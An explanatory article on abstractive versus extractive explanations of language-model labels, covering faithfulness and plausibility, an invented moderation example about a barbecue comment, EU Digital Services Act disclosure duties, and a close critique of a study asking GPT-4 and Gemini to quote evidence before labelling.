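# Abstractive and extractive explanations of model decisions

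## What abstractive and extractive explanations are

Language models are often used to label text, for example by marking a comment "remove", a claim "supported" by a scientific abstract, or a review "positive". The label is the model's decision. Often a person then has to accept or reject it, and the model can supply an explanation to help. An abstractive explanation is one the model writes in its own words. An extractive explanation consists of words, sentences or passages copied from the input.

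Here is an invented case. A model has to check a claim against a short notice from a town council.

- Document: The Harwick footbridge opened in May 2016. The council closed it for repairs in March 2019 and reopened it in June. About 900 people cross it each day.
- Claim: The Harwick footbridge was open throughout 2019.
- Label: refuted.
- Abstractive explanation: The bridge was shut for three months in 2019, so it cannot have been open all year.
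- Extractive explanation: "The council closed it for repairs in March 2019 and reopened it in June."

The extractive explanation is a single span, a continuous stretch of the input text, though other extractive explanations combine several spans. The reviewer's task is verification, which means using the explanation to help check whether the label is right. With the extractive explanation, the reviewer only has to compare one quoted sentence with the claim. The abstractive explanation is just as clear, but its "three months" does not appear in the notice. The model inferred that figure from the dates, which would fit a closure of anywhere from two months to nearly four. The inference does no harm here, but when such an inference is wrong and the reviewer accepts the label anyway, the result is overreliance, the acceptance of a model's output when it is wrong.

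Names for the two formats vary. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a survey of 65 datasets of human explanations, uses "highlights" for extractive explanations and lists "abstractive" as a synonym for free-text explanations, which aren't limited to the words of the input. Fact-checking researchers tend to call extractive explanations "evidence", and older papers call them "rationales". Kotonya and Toni (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Evaluating Explanations in Automated Fact Verification*, complain that the field has no agreed definition of an explanation, and their own "free-form" class includes both highlighted words and written prose.

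Chain of thought, the reasoning steps a model writes out before its answer, is a form of abstractive explanation. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) classifies it this way because the model synthesises the input into new text instead of pointing to it. Kotonya and Toni put it in a separate class, "deductive", because each statement leads to the next. For example, daffodils belong to a genus of perennials, and perennials live at least two years, so a daffodil can live that long. A reviewer can inspect such steps one at a time, which is an improvement over a bare verdict, but each step is still in the model's own words.

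Many explanations mix the two formats. *Reward Engineering for Generating Semi-structured Explanation* (2023) describes semi-structured explanations, which are natural language constrained in form, as combining properties of highlights and free text. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), presents CLUE, a system that first finds spans where a claim and its evidence agree or conflict, then guides the model to write an explanation around them. Other formats move gradually from quotation to free writing.

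### How written explanations became usual

Early work on explaining neural text classifiers was mostly extractive. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a model to select its own evidence. One network, the generator, reads a text and picks out some of its words. Another, the encoder, receives only those words and predicts the label, in this case a star rating. The two train together, without any human-marked evidence, to minimise this cost:

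cost(z, x, y) = ‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁‖z‖ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

Here x is the text, y the correct rating, and zₜ equals 1 if the generator keeps word t and 0 if it drops it. The squared term penalises inaccurate predictions made from the selected words alone. λ₁ sets the penalty for each word kept, and λ₂ the penalty for each switch between keeping and dropping, which favours phrases over scattered words. On beer reviews rated for appearance, the best version kept 14% of the words, and 96.3% of the words it kept were in sentences that annotators had marked as about appearance. The encoder saw only the selected words, so in that sense they did produce the rating. But the generator is also a neural network, and the selected words don't explain why it chose them.

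LIME, introduced the same year in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), explains the predictions of an existing classifier. It deletes random sets of words from a document, runs the classifier on each altered copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The fit gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, and the linear model may use only a limited number of words. Those words and their weights are the explanation. LIME doesn't need access to the classifier's internals, but it has to run the classifier many times. With 5,000 altered copies, explaining a prediction of a random forest, a fairly light classifier, took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of a deep image network took about ten minutes.

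Models that write explanations needed examples to learn from. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) supplied them by adding explanations to about 570,000 sentence pairs, each labelled for whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts a sentence about an adult walking away empty-handed. The annotator explained that holding a stick implies using one's hands. Annotators first highlighted the words that mattered, which is an extractive step, and then wrote an abstractive explanation that had to reuse at least half of those words. They also had to use some words they had not highlighted, because Camburu and colleagues held that a correct explanation states the link between the key words. Highlighting "stick" and "empty-handed" would leave the reader to infer that link.

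Large language models then made it possible to skip the special training, because a prompt can request a label and a reason in the same response. Chain-of-thought prompting dates from 2022, and Sun notes that its original purpose was to improve answers, with the readable trace as a by-product.

Elbakian and Carton give two reasons why extractive methods became less popular. Researchers found them inexpressive compared with free text, and the older techniques add parameters or computation to models that are already unwieldy. Some of the strongest models are also available only through an API that takes in text and returns text, so outsiders can't attach a trained extractor or read the model's internal signals. Asking the model for a written reason avoids all these problems.

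Only the complaint about expressiveness is about the format itself, though. A prompt can also ask the model to copy out the sentences it relies on, which is how Elbakian and Carton get their quotations. Getting quotations this way removes most of the practical case against them.

### Whether the label is right, whether the evidence supports it, whether the evidence caused it

A reviewer looking at the footbridge decision might want to know the answer to any of these questions. They are easy to confuse because in a good case the answer to all of them is yes. When something goes wrong, the answers quickly start to differ.

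Suppose the model had answered "refuted" and quoted "The Harwick footbridge opened in May 2016." The label would be right, but the evidence would be irrelevant. A correct label doesn't guarantee a correct reason, as Camburu and colleagues found with an early model they trained to give both a label and a written explanation. They graded its output on 100 test pairs by hand. It got 80 of the labels right, but only about 35% of the explanations for those 80 were correct. The model was a small recurrent network from 2018, so this rate is weak evidence about current systems.

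Now suppose the notice had ended by correcting the year of the repairs from 2019 to 2018. The sentence about the closure, quoted alone, would still seem to refute the claim, but the label would now be wrong. A quotation can be accurate and relevant yet omit the line that overturns it, and a reviewer who reads only the quotation will miss that line.

The cause of a label is harder to see from outside. Imagine that in the model's training data nearly every claim containing "throughout" was false, and that the model relies on that word alone. It correctly labels the claim "refuted" and quotes the closure, which supports the label but had no part in producing it. Real classifiers do behave like this. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on one that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words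 from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Camburu and colleagues hid the first sentence of each pair from a model, and it still got 66 of 100 labels right. A model asked for explanations, with the same sentence hidden, got only about 7 of 100 explanations right.

A reviewer verifying a decision mainly needs to know whether the label is right, and reads the evidence to find out. The cause of the decision matters more to someone who wants to repair the model or know how it will treat the next thousand documents. A correct decision about the footbridge does not reassure anyone who has learned that it depended on the word "throughout".

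### Faithfulness, plausibility and external faithfulness

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reports what produced the label, and plausible to the extent that it agrees with the reasons people would give. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers cause harm when they confuse the two. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, because it makes the prediction seem more legitimate than it is. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing, regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation is faithful.

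Plausibility is usually measured against gold evidence, the spans that human annotators marked as the grounds for the correct label. The more a model's highlights overlap with these spans, the more plausible they are considered. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark built from datasets with such annotations, states explicitly that this agreement does not establish whether the model relied on those spans. Gold evidence also has gaps. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that annotators are typically asked to mark a short selection that is enough to justify the label, and less often everything that supports it. In one of their examples, a reviewer calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and then refuses to waste any more words on it. If an annotator marks only the first remark, which is enough to justify the label "negative", a model that quotes the second would be scored as mistaken.

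Faithfulness has no comparable standard, because nobody can look up the model's true reasoning. When an explanation quotes the input, researchers can at least mask the quoted words and see whether the label changes. Sun observes that this test can't be applied to written explanations, because they were never part of the input and there is nothing to remove.

Elbakian and Carton concede that a prompted explanation, whether quoted or written, is text the model generates alongside the label, and that nothing guarantees it reflects how the model reached that label. They think a reviewer only needs the correctness of the explanation to indicate the correctness of the label, whatever happened inside the model. They call this external faithfulness, and they call accurately reflecting the model's reasoning internal faithfulness, by analogy with external and internal validity in experiments.

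Suppose a model labels 100 documents and gets 81 right. A reviewer finds that the quotation supports the label in 80 cases, and 76 of those labels are right. Of the other 20 labels, 5 are right. A label is therefore 95% likely to be correct when the quotation supports it and 25% likely when it doesn't, so checking quotations helps the reviewer a great deal in spotting wrong labels. If the rate had been 81% in both groups, the explanations would have been useless for verification.

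Jacovi and Goldberg had already imagined an extreme case of this, as a warning. Their fictional system highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with it because the punctuation highlights would alert them to errors, but every highlight would be a false report of what the model used. The example shows that better user performance is not evidence of internal faithfulness. From Elbakian and Carton's perspective, it also shows that a reviewer can benefit from explanations that don't reflect what the model used. Both readings seem right, and the choice between them depends on what the explanation is for. The benefit lasts only as long as the highlights correlate with correctness, and a user who doesn't know how the highlights are produced can't tell when that stops.

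### Expressiveness, checkability and cost

Expressiveness is the range of reasons an explanation format can convey. Free text is clearly the more expressive format because it can bring in background knowledge, connect two distant sentences, or report that something is missing from the document. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) write in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* that more abstract explanations are easier for people to understand but may reflect the model's behaviour less.

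Checkability is how readily a reviewer can test an explanation against the document. If the explanation is a quotation, a text search shows whether the document contains those words, and the reviewer then has to decide only whether they support the label. A written explanation can't be checked with a text search in this way. Elbakian and Carton therefore prefer quotations for verification, though they grant that quotations may be unfaithful. They support this preference with an invented moderation decision about a comment on barbecue.

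Whoever runs the model has to produce the explanation, which takes training, computing time or repeated runs, and the reviewer has to spend minutes reading to check it. A one-line written reason takes few resources to produce and is quick to read, but confirming it means going back to the document, which a careless reviewer won't do. Quotations spare the reviewer that step only if they are short. A model that quoted the entire document would leave out nothing, but the reviewer would have to read all of it, so Lei and colleagues penalized their generator for every word it kept.

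## A harmless comment removed as a personal attack

Elbakian and Carton illustrate their preference for quotations with a single moderation mistake. A user praises some barbecue, and a model that moderates the platform decides to remove the comment. They pair the same wrong label with three different explanations (the asterisks are theirs):

- Comment: "I just had some b****'n great barbecue from a new restaurant!"
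- Label: remove.
- Written explanation: "The comment uses the word 'b****', which is a personal attack."
- Chain of thought: the same sentence, then a step stating that the platform's rules forbid personal attacks, then the decision to remove.
- Quotation: "I just had some b****'n great barbecue from a new restaurant!"

Elbakian and Carton call these examples artificial, and their experiments on real documents did not involve human reviewers. The barbecue comment can therefore show how an explanation might leave a reviewer with nothing to object to, but not how often that happens.

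### The false premise

The written explanation is a short argument with one premise left unstated. In full, it goes like this:

1. The comment contains the word "b****".
2. Using that word here is a personal attack.
3. The platform forbids personal attacks.
4. So the platform should remove the comment.

Premise 1 is true, or nearly so. The explanation drops the "'n" that turns an insulting noun into slang for "excellent", but a text search for "b****" would still find those letters in the comment. Premise 3 is also true. The conclusion follows from the premises, so if it is wrong, at least one of them must be false. The false one is premise 2, because a personal attack must be aimed at a person, and this comment mentions only a meal and a restaurant.

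Premise 2 is the model's interpretation, but a reviewer could easily mistake it for a fact about the comment because it shares a sentence with premise 1, which is a fact. The explanation leaves out "great barbecue from a new restaurant", the words that would lead a reviewer to reject this interpretation. If the user had written "The owner is a b****", the model could have given the same explanation, and the removal would have been correct. A reviewer who sees only the explanation can't tell which of the two comments the model removed.

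The chain of thought has the same fault. It adds premise 3 and the conclusion, which is a small gain because the reviewer can now check that the platform has such a rule. But the later steps still depend on premise 2. The model could write another page about how serious the attack was and what penalty the user deserves without mentioning barbecue. Extra steps only help the reviewer if they include words from the comment. A model that went back to ask what "b****'n" describes might well notice its mistake and change the label. That would be a good reason to have it reason at length, but it's a different benefit from helping a reviewer catch a mistake the model has already made.

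The quotation is also incomplete because it doesn't name the rule. A reviewer who sees "remove" next to a sentence praising a new restaurant might guess that the platform bans advertising, in which case the removal could be right. Elbakian and Carton write that only the quotation gives a basis for refuting the decision. That seems right as far as evidence goes, but the reviewer also needs to know that the alleged offence is a personal attack. A more specific label or a few written words beside the quotation would supply that information.

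### What an explanation has to contain

The example suggests that an explanation lets a reviewer refute a wrong label only if it includes the detail that makes the label wrong. A reviewer can test this by asking whether the label would be right for any document that fits the explanation. If it would, the explanation isn't enough to refute the label. "The comment contains 'b****'" is true of many real insults, so it can't show that a removal was a mistake.

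An explanation can be consistent with a label without being evidence for it. A careful reviewer could notice this and open the comment, but the written explanation reads like a complete answer, so it gives the reviewer no particular reason to look further.

The condition holds for other kinds of decision too. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), a preprint on what organisations should record about their decisions, constructs a case about clinical-trial registries. An automated system has to flag a change to a trial's entry as "material" if someone made it after the trial began enrolling patients. In this case, the system has flagged a change made before the start date. Everything in the record is true but the decision is wrong, and a reader can discover the error by applying the rule to the dates. Without the start date, the reader couldn't detect the error, just as the reviewer couldn't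 without hearing about the barbecue.

A summary can lose the crucial detail in several ways. The model may replace the evidence with its interpretation, as it does with "a personal attack". It may drop context, such as the barbecue. Or it may add claims that aren't in the source, such as that the comment insults the restaurant's owner.

Some of these losses are easier to notice than others. A reader can tell from the explanation alone that "a personal attack" is a judgement, and can ask what it rests on. But the explanation gives no sign that context was dropped, and an invented fact looks like any other until someone compares it with the source. Brandes also constructed a record with an invented fact, by taking a true account of how annotators settled a label and changing a dissenting vote to agreement. The false record was readable and passed all four of his automatic checks. Only a comparison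 with a record that the decision-maker hadn't written, such as the annotation platform's log, would have exposed it.

Verbatim quotation protects against two of these losses. If someone confirms that the quoted words are in the document, the model can't have invented them or replaced them with its own reading. Quotation doesn't protect against dropped context, because any quotation shorter than the document leaves something out.

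### Changing the example

If the model had quoted only "b****", its explanation would still be extractive, but it wouldn't show that the comment was not a personal attack, because a quotation from a real insult would contain the same word. Older extractive methods are prone to this problem. A LIME word list with "b****" at the top would help the reviewer no more than the written explanation did.

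If the model had labelled the comment "remove" and written "The comment uses 'b****'n' to say how good the barbecue was," a reviewer could have seen from this abstractive explanation that the label was wrong, since praising barbecue isn't a personal attack. A reviewer can catch the mistake with either an abstractive or an extractive explanation, as long as it keeps the detail about the barbecue.

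Quotation does make that more likely, though. To write that the word describes the barbecue, the model would have to interpret the comment correctly, and then it probably wouldn't have removed it. When a model misreads a document, the same misreading can produce both the wrong label and a written explanation that agrees with it. To quote the sentence, the model only has to find the word that led to the removal and copy the whole sentence around it, so the quotation includes the mention of the barbecue even though the model misread the comment. This argument works for whole sentences and gets weaker as quotations get shorter.

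It also depends on the important detail being close to the words that caught the model's attention. Suppose the comment had continued:

"I just had some b****'n great barbecue from a new restaurant! Only joking, it was foul, and so is the b**** who runs the place."

The model labels this comment "keep" and quotes the first sentence. The quotation is accurate but leaves out the line that shows the label is wrong, which takes back the praise and attacks a person. The same thing happened with the footbridge notice, where the quotation left out a correction to the date at the end.

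Selective quotation can also make a harmless comment look abusive. A user might write, "'You stupid b****.' A man shouted that at my sister on the bus today, and nobody helped her." The opening words, quoted alone, seem to justify removal, but the next sentence shows that the user is reporting someone else's abuse.

A single quotation can be enough to justify removing a comment as a personal attack, if the quoted passage attacks someone and the surrounding text doesn't change its meaning. But keeping the comment under the same rule requires that no part of it be an attack, which a moderator can't show without quoting the whole comment. Reviewers should therefore be more suspicious of a quotation offered in support of "keep" than of one offered in support of "remove".

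This also limits what the original quotation proves. If the barbecue sentence is the entire comment, the removal was a mistake. If the comment is longer, the quotation shows only that this sentence was a bad reason to remove it, since the rest might contain a real attack. In practice that may still be enough to reverse the removal, because a platform should have a reason for taking a comment down, and the reason it gave was false.

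A system can reduce the risk by showing the quotation within the document, or by having the model also quote the strongest evidence against its label. Both methods give the reviewer more to read, and a model that has misread the comment may fail to identify that evidence.

### Why not just read the comment?

The obvious objection is that the reviewer could read the comment. It is only eleven words long, so reading it takes no longer than reading the explanation, and it solves the problem completely. For short comments this objection seems decisive to me, and a moderation tool that hid them behind summaries would be badly designed.

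The objection gets weaker as documents get longer. If a model checks a claim against a forty-page report, a reviewer who reads all forty pages saves no time by using the model. The objection also gets weaker as the number of decisions grows. Since September 2023, large platforms have had to report each moderation action they take in the EU to a public database. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) analyses 353.12 million of these records, submitted by the eight largest social media platforms in the first 100 days. At ten seconds per decision, reviewing one day's average of 3.5 million would take about 9,800 hours, or more than 1,200 people working eight-hour shifts. Not all of these decisions concern text, and nobody proposes to review every one, but even a small sample would take a lot of reading.

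Finally, some people who want to check a removal can't read the removed comment, so they have to rely on whatever the platform discloses.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

In the EU, the Digital Services Act sets the minimum for that disclosure. Under Article 17, a hosting service that restricts a user's content as illegal or against its terms must send the user a "statement of reasons". The statement must cover the "facts and circumstances relied on in taking the decision", any use of automated means, the law or rule applied, why the content breaks it, and how to appeal. It must be as precise and specific as reasonably possible and give the user enough information to appeal effectively.

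Article 17 does not expressly require the platform to quote the content. A platform could argue that "The comment uses the word 'b****', which is a personal attack" states a fact, a ground and an explanation. A user could reply that the platform can quote one sentence, so a statement without the quote is less specific than the law requires. In its complaint against Facebook, *Beschwerde Moderationsentscheidungen gegen Facebook Art. 17 und 24 DSA*, the campaign group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) interprets the duty to state the facts as a duty to clearly identify the specific content that the platform restricted. Even under that interpretation, a link to the comment might be enough.

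The missing words matter less to the user who wrote them. A user who knows which comment the platform removed knows it was about barbecue and can see that the explanation is wrong, but needs a way to tell the platform so. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that users appealing Meta's decisions could not explain their reasons or provide supporting evidence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Meta has since made a binding commitment to add a text box for explanations and let users attach up to three files.

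Outsiders are worse off. Online platforms must also send their statements of reasons to the public database, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the database does not contain the moderated content and directs researchers who want it to a separate access procedure under Article 40 of the Act. The Commission's *API and Schema* lists a compulsory field of up to 5,000 characters for the facts behind the decision and another of up to 2,000 for why the content broke the rule, but no field for the removed text. A platform could paste the barbecue comment into the facts field, but it has to leave out personal data, which would often make it hard to quote an attack on a named person.

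Platforms often write less informative explanations in these fields than the barbecue one. Brandes examined 25 statements from 25 platforms and found that in 18 of them no free text explained why the item broke the rule. On a stricter reading, the figure was 24. Most of the 18 repeated the rule or category, described the moderation process, or named no rule. One platform filled the compulsory facts field with the word "VIDE", French for "empty". In the best statement, a platform explained that it had removed a browser extension for requesting two permissions the extension didn't use. The platform named both permissions, so a developer who did use them could show that the decision was wrong.

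The sample is small, and 23 of the statements come from a single day. A language model graded them, and Brandes checked the grades himself, without an independent coder. He also didn't see the versions that platforms sent to users, which may contain more detail. But *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the database, arguing that the structure of the reporting tools lets platforms comply formally while giving only minimal or vague details.

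Lack of access to the content also affects people who review removals. Appeals Centre Europe is one of the bodies that settle disputes between users and platforms out of court. Its *Transparency Report May 2026* (2026) explains that when a platform doesn't supply the content in an eligible case, the Centre makes a "default decision" in the user's favour. The DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (2026) counts over 7,000 such decisions, compared with about 3,000 in which the Centre could examine the content. Because the Centre couldn't check the content, a default decision doesn't establish that the platform was wrong, and some of those users may well have broken the rules.

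## Asking a model to quote its evidence before it decides

To find out whether models quote well enough to expose wrong labels on real documents, and not only in an invented case like the barbecue comment, Elbakian and Carton tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now several generations old. They took 300 items from each of five datasets that include gold evidence:

- MultiRC has short paragraphs with questions about them. The model decides whether a proposed answer is true or false.
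- SciFact pairs scientific claims with abstracts. The model decides whether the abstract supports the claim, contradicts it or gives too little information.
- WikiAttack has comments from Wikipedia discussions. The model decides whether a comment contains a personal attack.
- Evidence Inference has scientific articles that compare treatments. The model decides whether one treatment significantly increased an outcome relative to another, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference.
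- HealthFC pairs health claims with systematic reviews or trial reports. The model decides whether the document supports the claim, refutes it or gives too little information.

The researchers tested every item with seven prompts. The zero-shot prompt gives only the task and the document, and the few-shot prompt adds two solved examples for each possible label. Two more also require quotations, one before the label and the other after it. Of the last three, one supplies the gold evidence along with the document, one supplies it instead of the document, and one supplies the document with that evidence deleted.

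One SciFact item shows why it may help to ask a model to quote its evidence before it decides. The claim is "Gene expression does not vary appreciably across genetically identical cells", and the abstract opens by stating that such cells can differ markedly. When GPT-4 had to give a label and then quote its evidence, it answered that the abstract gave too little information, and it quoted nothing. When it received only the opening sentence, it correctly answered that the claim was contradicted, so it could understand the evidence but had failed to pick it out of the full abstract.

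### Copying the words correctly

Elbakian and Carton searched each document for the model's quotations and counted a failure when none appeared verbatim. The failure rate was between 0 and 4.33% in seven of the ten combinations of model and dataset. In the other three, GPT-4 failed on 40.33% of Evidence Inference items and 15.33% of HealthFC items, and Gemini failed on 25% of Evidence Inference items.

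Document length is the most likely cause of the Evidence Inference result. The documents in both datasets were too long for the standard GPT-4, so the researchers used GPT-4 Turbo, which they consider weaker. The switch probably also explains part of the HealthFC result, since Gemini failed on only 0.33% of the same items.

The test is also lenient, because a model passes with one exact quotation even if it garbled all the others. Elbakian and Carton conclude that the strongest models could "by and large" quote reliably, which seems fair for short documents. But reviewers need quotations most when a document is long, and GPT-4 produced no usable quotations in two out of five cases on the Evidence Inference articles.

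### Did quoting improve the labels?

These are GPT-4's accuracy figures, in per cent:

| Dataset | Few-shot, no quotations | Label, then quotations | Quotations, then label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 89.3 | 89.7 | 86.1 |
| SciFact | 84.3 | 87.0 | 83.3 |
| WikiAttack | 77.7 | 79.0 | 74.3 |
| Evidence Inference | 80.9 | 87.0 | 88.8 |
| HealthFC | 73.3 | 83.5 | 78.3 |

Quoting first raised GPT-4's accuracy by 7.9 points on Evidence Inference and 5.0 on HealthFC compared with few-shot prompting. Gemini gained 6.4 and 3.2 points. Elbakian and Carton suggest that requiring quotes helps more with longer documents.

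The gain on Evidence Inference is uncertain because the accuracy after quoting covers only the items for which the model produced a valid quotation. GPT-4 did so for 179 of the 300 items and labelled 159 of those correctly. The few-shot prompt didn't ask for quotations, so its accuracy presumably covers all 300 items, which would mean about 243 correct labels. To match that total when quoting, GPT-4 would have needed to label 84 of the 121 excluded items (69%) correctly. If it tended to misquote the articles it had trouble understanding, it may well have done worse than that, in which case quoting reduced its accuracy.

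On HealthFC, the break-even point is only 21 of 46 excluded items, so GPT-4's gain there is easier to believe. Gemini excluded almost nothing there, so its 3.2-point difference comes from a fair comparison, but it amounts to about ten items.

GPT-4 was significantly more accurate on MultiRC, SciFact and HealthFC when it gave the label before quoting its evidence. Gemini showed no significant differences between the two orders. The paper's introduction states that the order does not matter, which is true of Gemini but not of GPT-4 on those three datasets.

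The HealthFC row is puzzling in another way, because GPT-4 was 10.2 points more accurate with a label followed by quotations than with no quotations. A model writes its answer from left to right, so quotations that come after the label can't have helped to produce it. Something else must have helped, perhaps the solved examples, which in this prompt showed evidence as well as labels, or perhaps the exclusion of difficult items again. Either way, better labels are a weak reason to make a model quote first.

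### Comparing quotations with gold evidence

The better reason is that the quotations might help a reviewer notice wrong labels. To test this, Elbakian and Carton compared the quotations with the gold evidence, using three standard measures. Precision is the share of the quoted text that is gold evidence, and recall is the share of the gold evidence that the model quoted. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

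Suppose annotators marked sentences 2 and 5 of a ten-sentence abstract as gold evidence, and the model quotes sentences 2, 3 and 4. One of its three sentences is gold evidence, so precision is 1/3. It found one of the two gold sentences, so recall is 1/2, and F1 is 0.4. If it had quoted the whole abstract, recall would have been 1, but precision would have dropped to 0.2 and F1 to 0.33.

GPT-4's averages, when it quoted first, were as follows:

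| Dataset | F1, right labels | F1, wrong labels | Recall, wrong labels | Precision, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| SciFact | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| WikiAttack | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| HealthFC | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Quotations match the gold evidence better when the model's label is right than when it is wrong, with a gap in F1 of 0.65 on SciFact, 0.70 on WikiAttack and 0.24 on Evidence Inference. On HealthFC the gap is 0.08, which could be chance, and the quotations matched poorly whether the label was right or wrong. Gemini had gaps of 0.66 on both SciFact and WikiAttack. Elbakian and Carton read these results as strong evidence that, on some datasets, bad quotations are associated with wrong labels.

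Some of Gemini's other F1 scores can't be right as reported. On Evidence Inference, its F1 averaged 0.83 when its label was right and 0.81 when it was wrong, so the researchers infer that when Gemini was wrong, it had usually found the evidence but misread it. But for the wrong labels, its recall was 0.41 and its precision 0.39. F1 is never higher than the average of precision and recall, so over the same documents it could not have averaged more than 0.40. One possible explanation is that the F1 average left out documents where the quotations missed the gold evidence entirely, since the formula then divides zero by zero. Gemini does seem to have quoted worse when it was wrong, because its recall and precision were both at least 0.2 higher for right labels.

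### Documents with nothing to quote

The two largest gaps, on SciFact and WikiAttack, have a different problem, which is that many of the examples contain no evidence to mark. Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) introduced SciFact in *Fact or Fiction*. They asked annotators for evidence only when an abstract supported or refuted the claim, and 112 of the 300 claims in the development set have none. WikiAttack comes from Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018), in *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, whose figures imply that about 55% of the comments contain no attack.

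For those harmless comments, F1 measures only whether the model's label was right. If the model correctly answers "no attack" and quotes nothing, it agrees perfectly with the annotators. If it wrongly answers "attack", it has to quote something, and there is no gold evidence for the quotation to match.

Elbakian and Carton don't explain how they scored these items, but when there was nothing to find, they probably counted recall as 1, and precision and F1 as 0 if the model quoted something anyway. For GPT-4's wrong labels on WikiAttack, recall was 0.92 and precision 0.18, which would normally mean that the model had quoted far too much. But a document with those scores would have an F1 of 0.30, and the average F1 in the table is 0.15, which is lower even than the precision. SciFact has the same pattern.

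The scores for correct labels support the same conclusion. When Carton and colleagues compared each human annotator's highlights, word by word, with the majority choice of the others, the average F1 was 0.55. GPT-4 scored 0.85 on the comments it labelled correctly. The two studies may have counted matches slightly differently, but GPT-4 is unlikely to have been that much better than people at predicting what people would highlight. It probably got a perfect score on many harmless comments by quoting nothing.

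A reviewer might still catch these mistakes from the quotations, as in the barbecue example, but the F1 gap doesn't measure that, since it would be just as large if the quotations looked damning.

Wadden and colleagues avoid this problem when scoring SciFact by pooling the sentences from every document and calculating a single precision and recall. If a model quotes sentences from a document without gold evidence, they count as errors, but it doesn't get a perfect score for quoting nothing. Another solution would be to report results for documents with gold evidence separately.

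Without either correction, the other three datasets are a better guide than SciFact and WikiAttack. MultiRC and Evidence Inference have evidence marked for every kind of answer. HealthFC appears to as well, since *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) used evidence sentences chosen by the dataset's creators for all three labels. GPT-4's gaps were 0.12 on MultiRC, 0.24 on Evidence Inference and 0.08 on HealthFC, though the Evidence Inference figure is based on just 20 wrong labels. Bad quotations and bad labels do seem to be related, but the relationship is much weaker than the SciFact and WikiAttack results suggest.

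The experiment also starts from labels known to be right or wrong, but a reviewer starts from a quotation and has no gold evidence to compare it with. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it can't show how often people would judge the label correctly.

### Missed, confounding and misread evidence

If a model quotes the crucial sentence but misreads it, a reviewer can read the sentence correctly and fix the label. A wrong label is harder to fix when the model never quoted that sentence, because the reviewer doesn't have the evidence needed to correct it.

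Elbakian and Carton therefore sorted the wrong labels from the quote-first prompt by whether the quotations covered the gold evidence and whether the model got the label right when the prompt supplied that evidence.

- Missed evidence: the model didn't quote the gold evidence, but got the label right once it had it.
- Confounding evidence: the model quoted the gold evidence and got the label right when the prompt pointed to that evidence. The researchers blame the other material it had quoted.
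- Misinterpretation: the model quoted the gold evidence and was wrong even when the prompt pointed to it.
- Unexplained: the model didn't quote the gold evidence and was still wrong when it had it.

For GPT-4 the counts were:

| Dataset | Missed | Confounding | Misinterpretation | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 5 | 9 | 17 | 10 |
| SciFact | 5 | 30 | 8 | 7 |
| WikiAttack | 0 | 26 | 46 | 5 |
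| Evidence Inference | 5 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| HealthFC | 40 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

On MultiRC, SciFact and WikiAttack, most errors fall under confounding evidence or misinterpretation. The researchers find this hopeful because in both cases the reviewer has the right evidence.

If recall did count as 1 for items without gold evidence, however, then every harmless comment that GPT-4 called an attack was sorted as a case where it had found the gold evidence, because there was none to miss. Many of the 46 WikiAttack "misinterpretations" are probably of this kind. In those cases, GPT-4 misread harmless words and hadn't located any key evidence.

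On SciFact, the prompt that supplies the evidence may also reveal the answer. *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (2026) reports that in SciFact's training data, the evidence field is empty for all claims labelled "not enough information" and for no others. Suppose GPT-4 wrongly labels a claim as supported by an abstract and quotes an irrelevant sentence. In the second prompt the evidence field is empty, and GPT-4 switches to "not enough information". The sorting then counts this as an error caused by confounding evidence, but the model may have learned from the solved examples that an empty field means "not enough information". This could account for many of the 30 SciFact cases.

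Some errors will also have moved between groups by chance. Both models ran with settings that make their answers vary, and each item came with randomly chosen examples, so some labels would have changed if the same prompt had been run again. Repeating the quote-first prompt would have shown how many labels changed this way.

The MultiRC and HealthFC counts are more trustworthy. On MultiRC, GPT-4 quoted the relevant sentences in 26 of its 41 errors, so a careful reader could have corrected those errors from the quotations. On HealthFC, it missed the gold evidence in 44 of its 55 errors, and in 40 of those it answered correctly once it was given the evidence. A reviewer who saw only its quotations would often have lacked the passage needed to object. Better search within the document might have prevented many of these errors, but the reviewer would have had to search by hand.

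### When missing the gold evidence does no harm

Models also often missed the gold evidence and still gave the right label. To find out why, Elbakian and Carton deleted the gold evidence from the document for every item with low recall and tested the model again. On HealthFC, GPT-4 had low recall on 150 items and labelled 103 of them correctly without the gold evidence. On Evidence Inference, it labelled 38 of 50 such items correctly. They conclude that these documents usually contained other evidence that was good enough.

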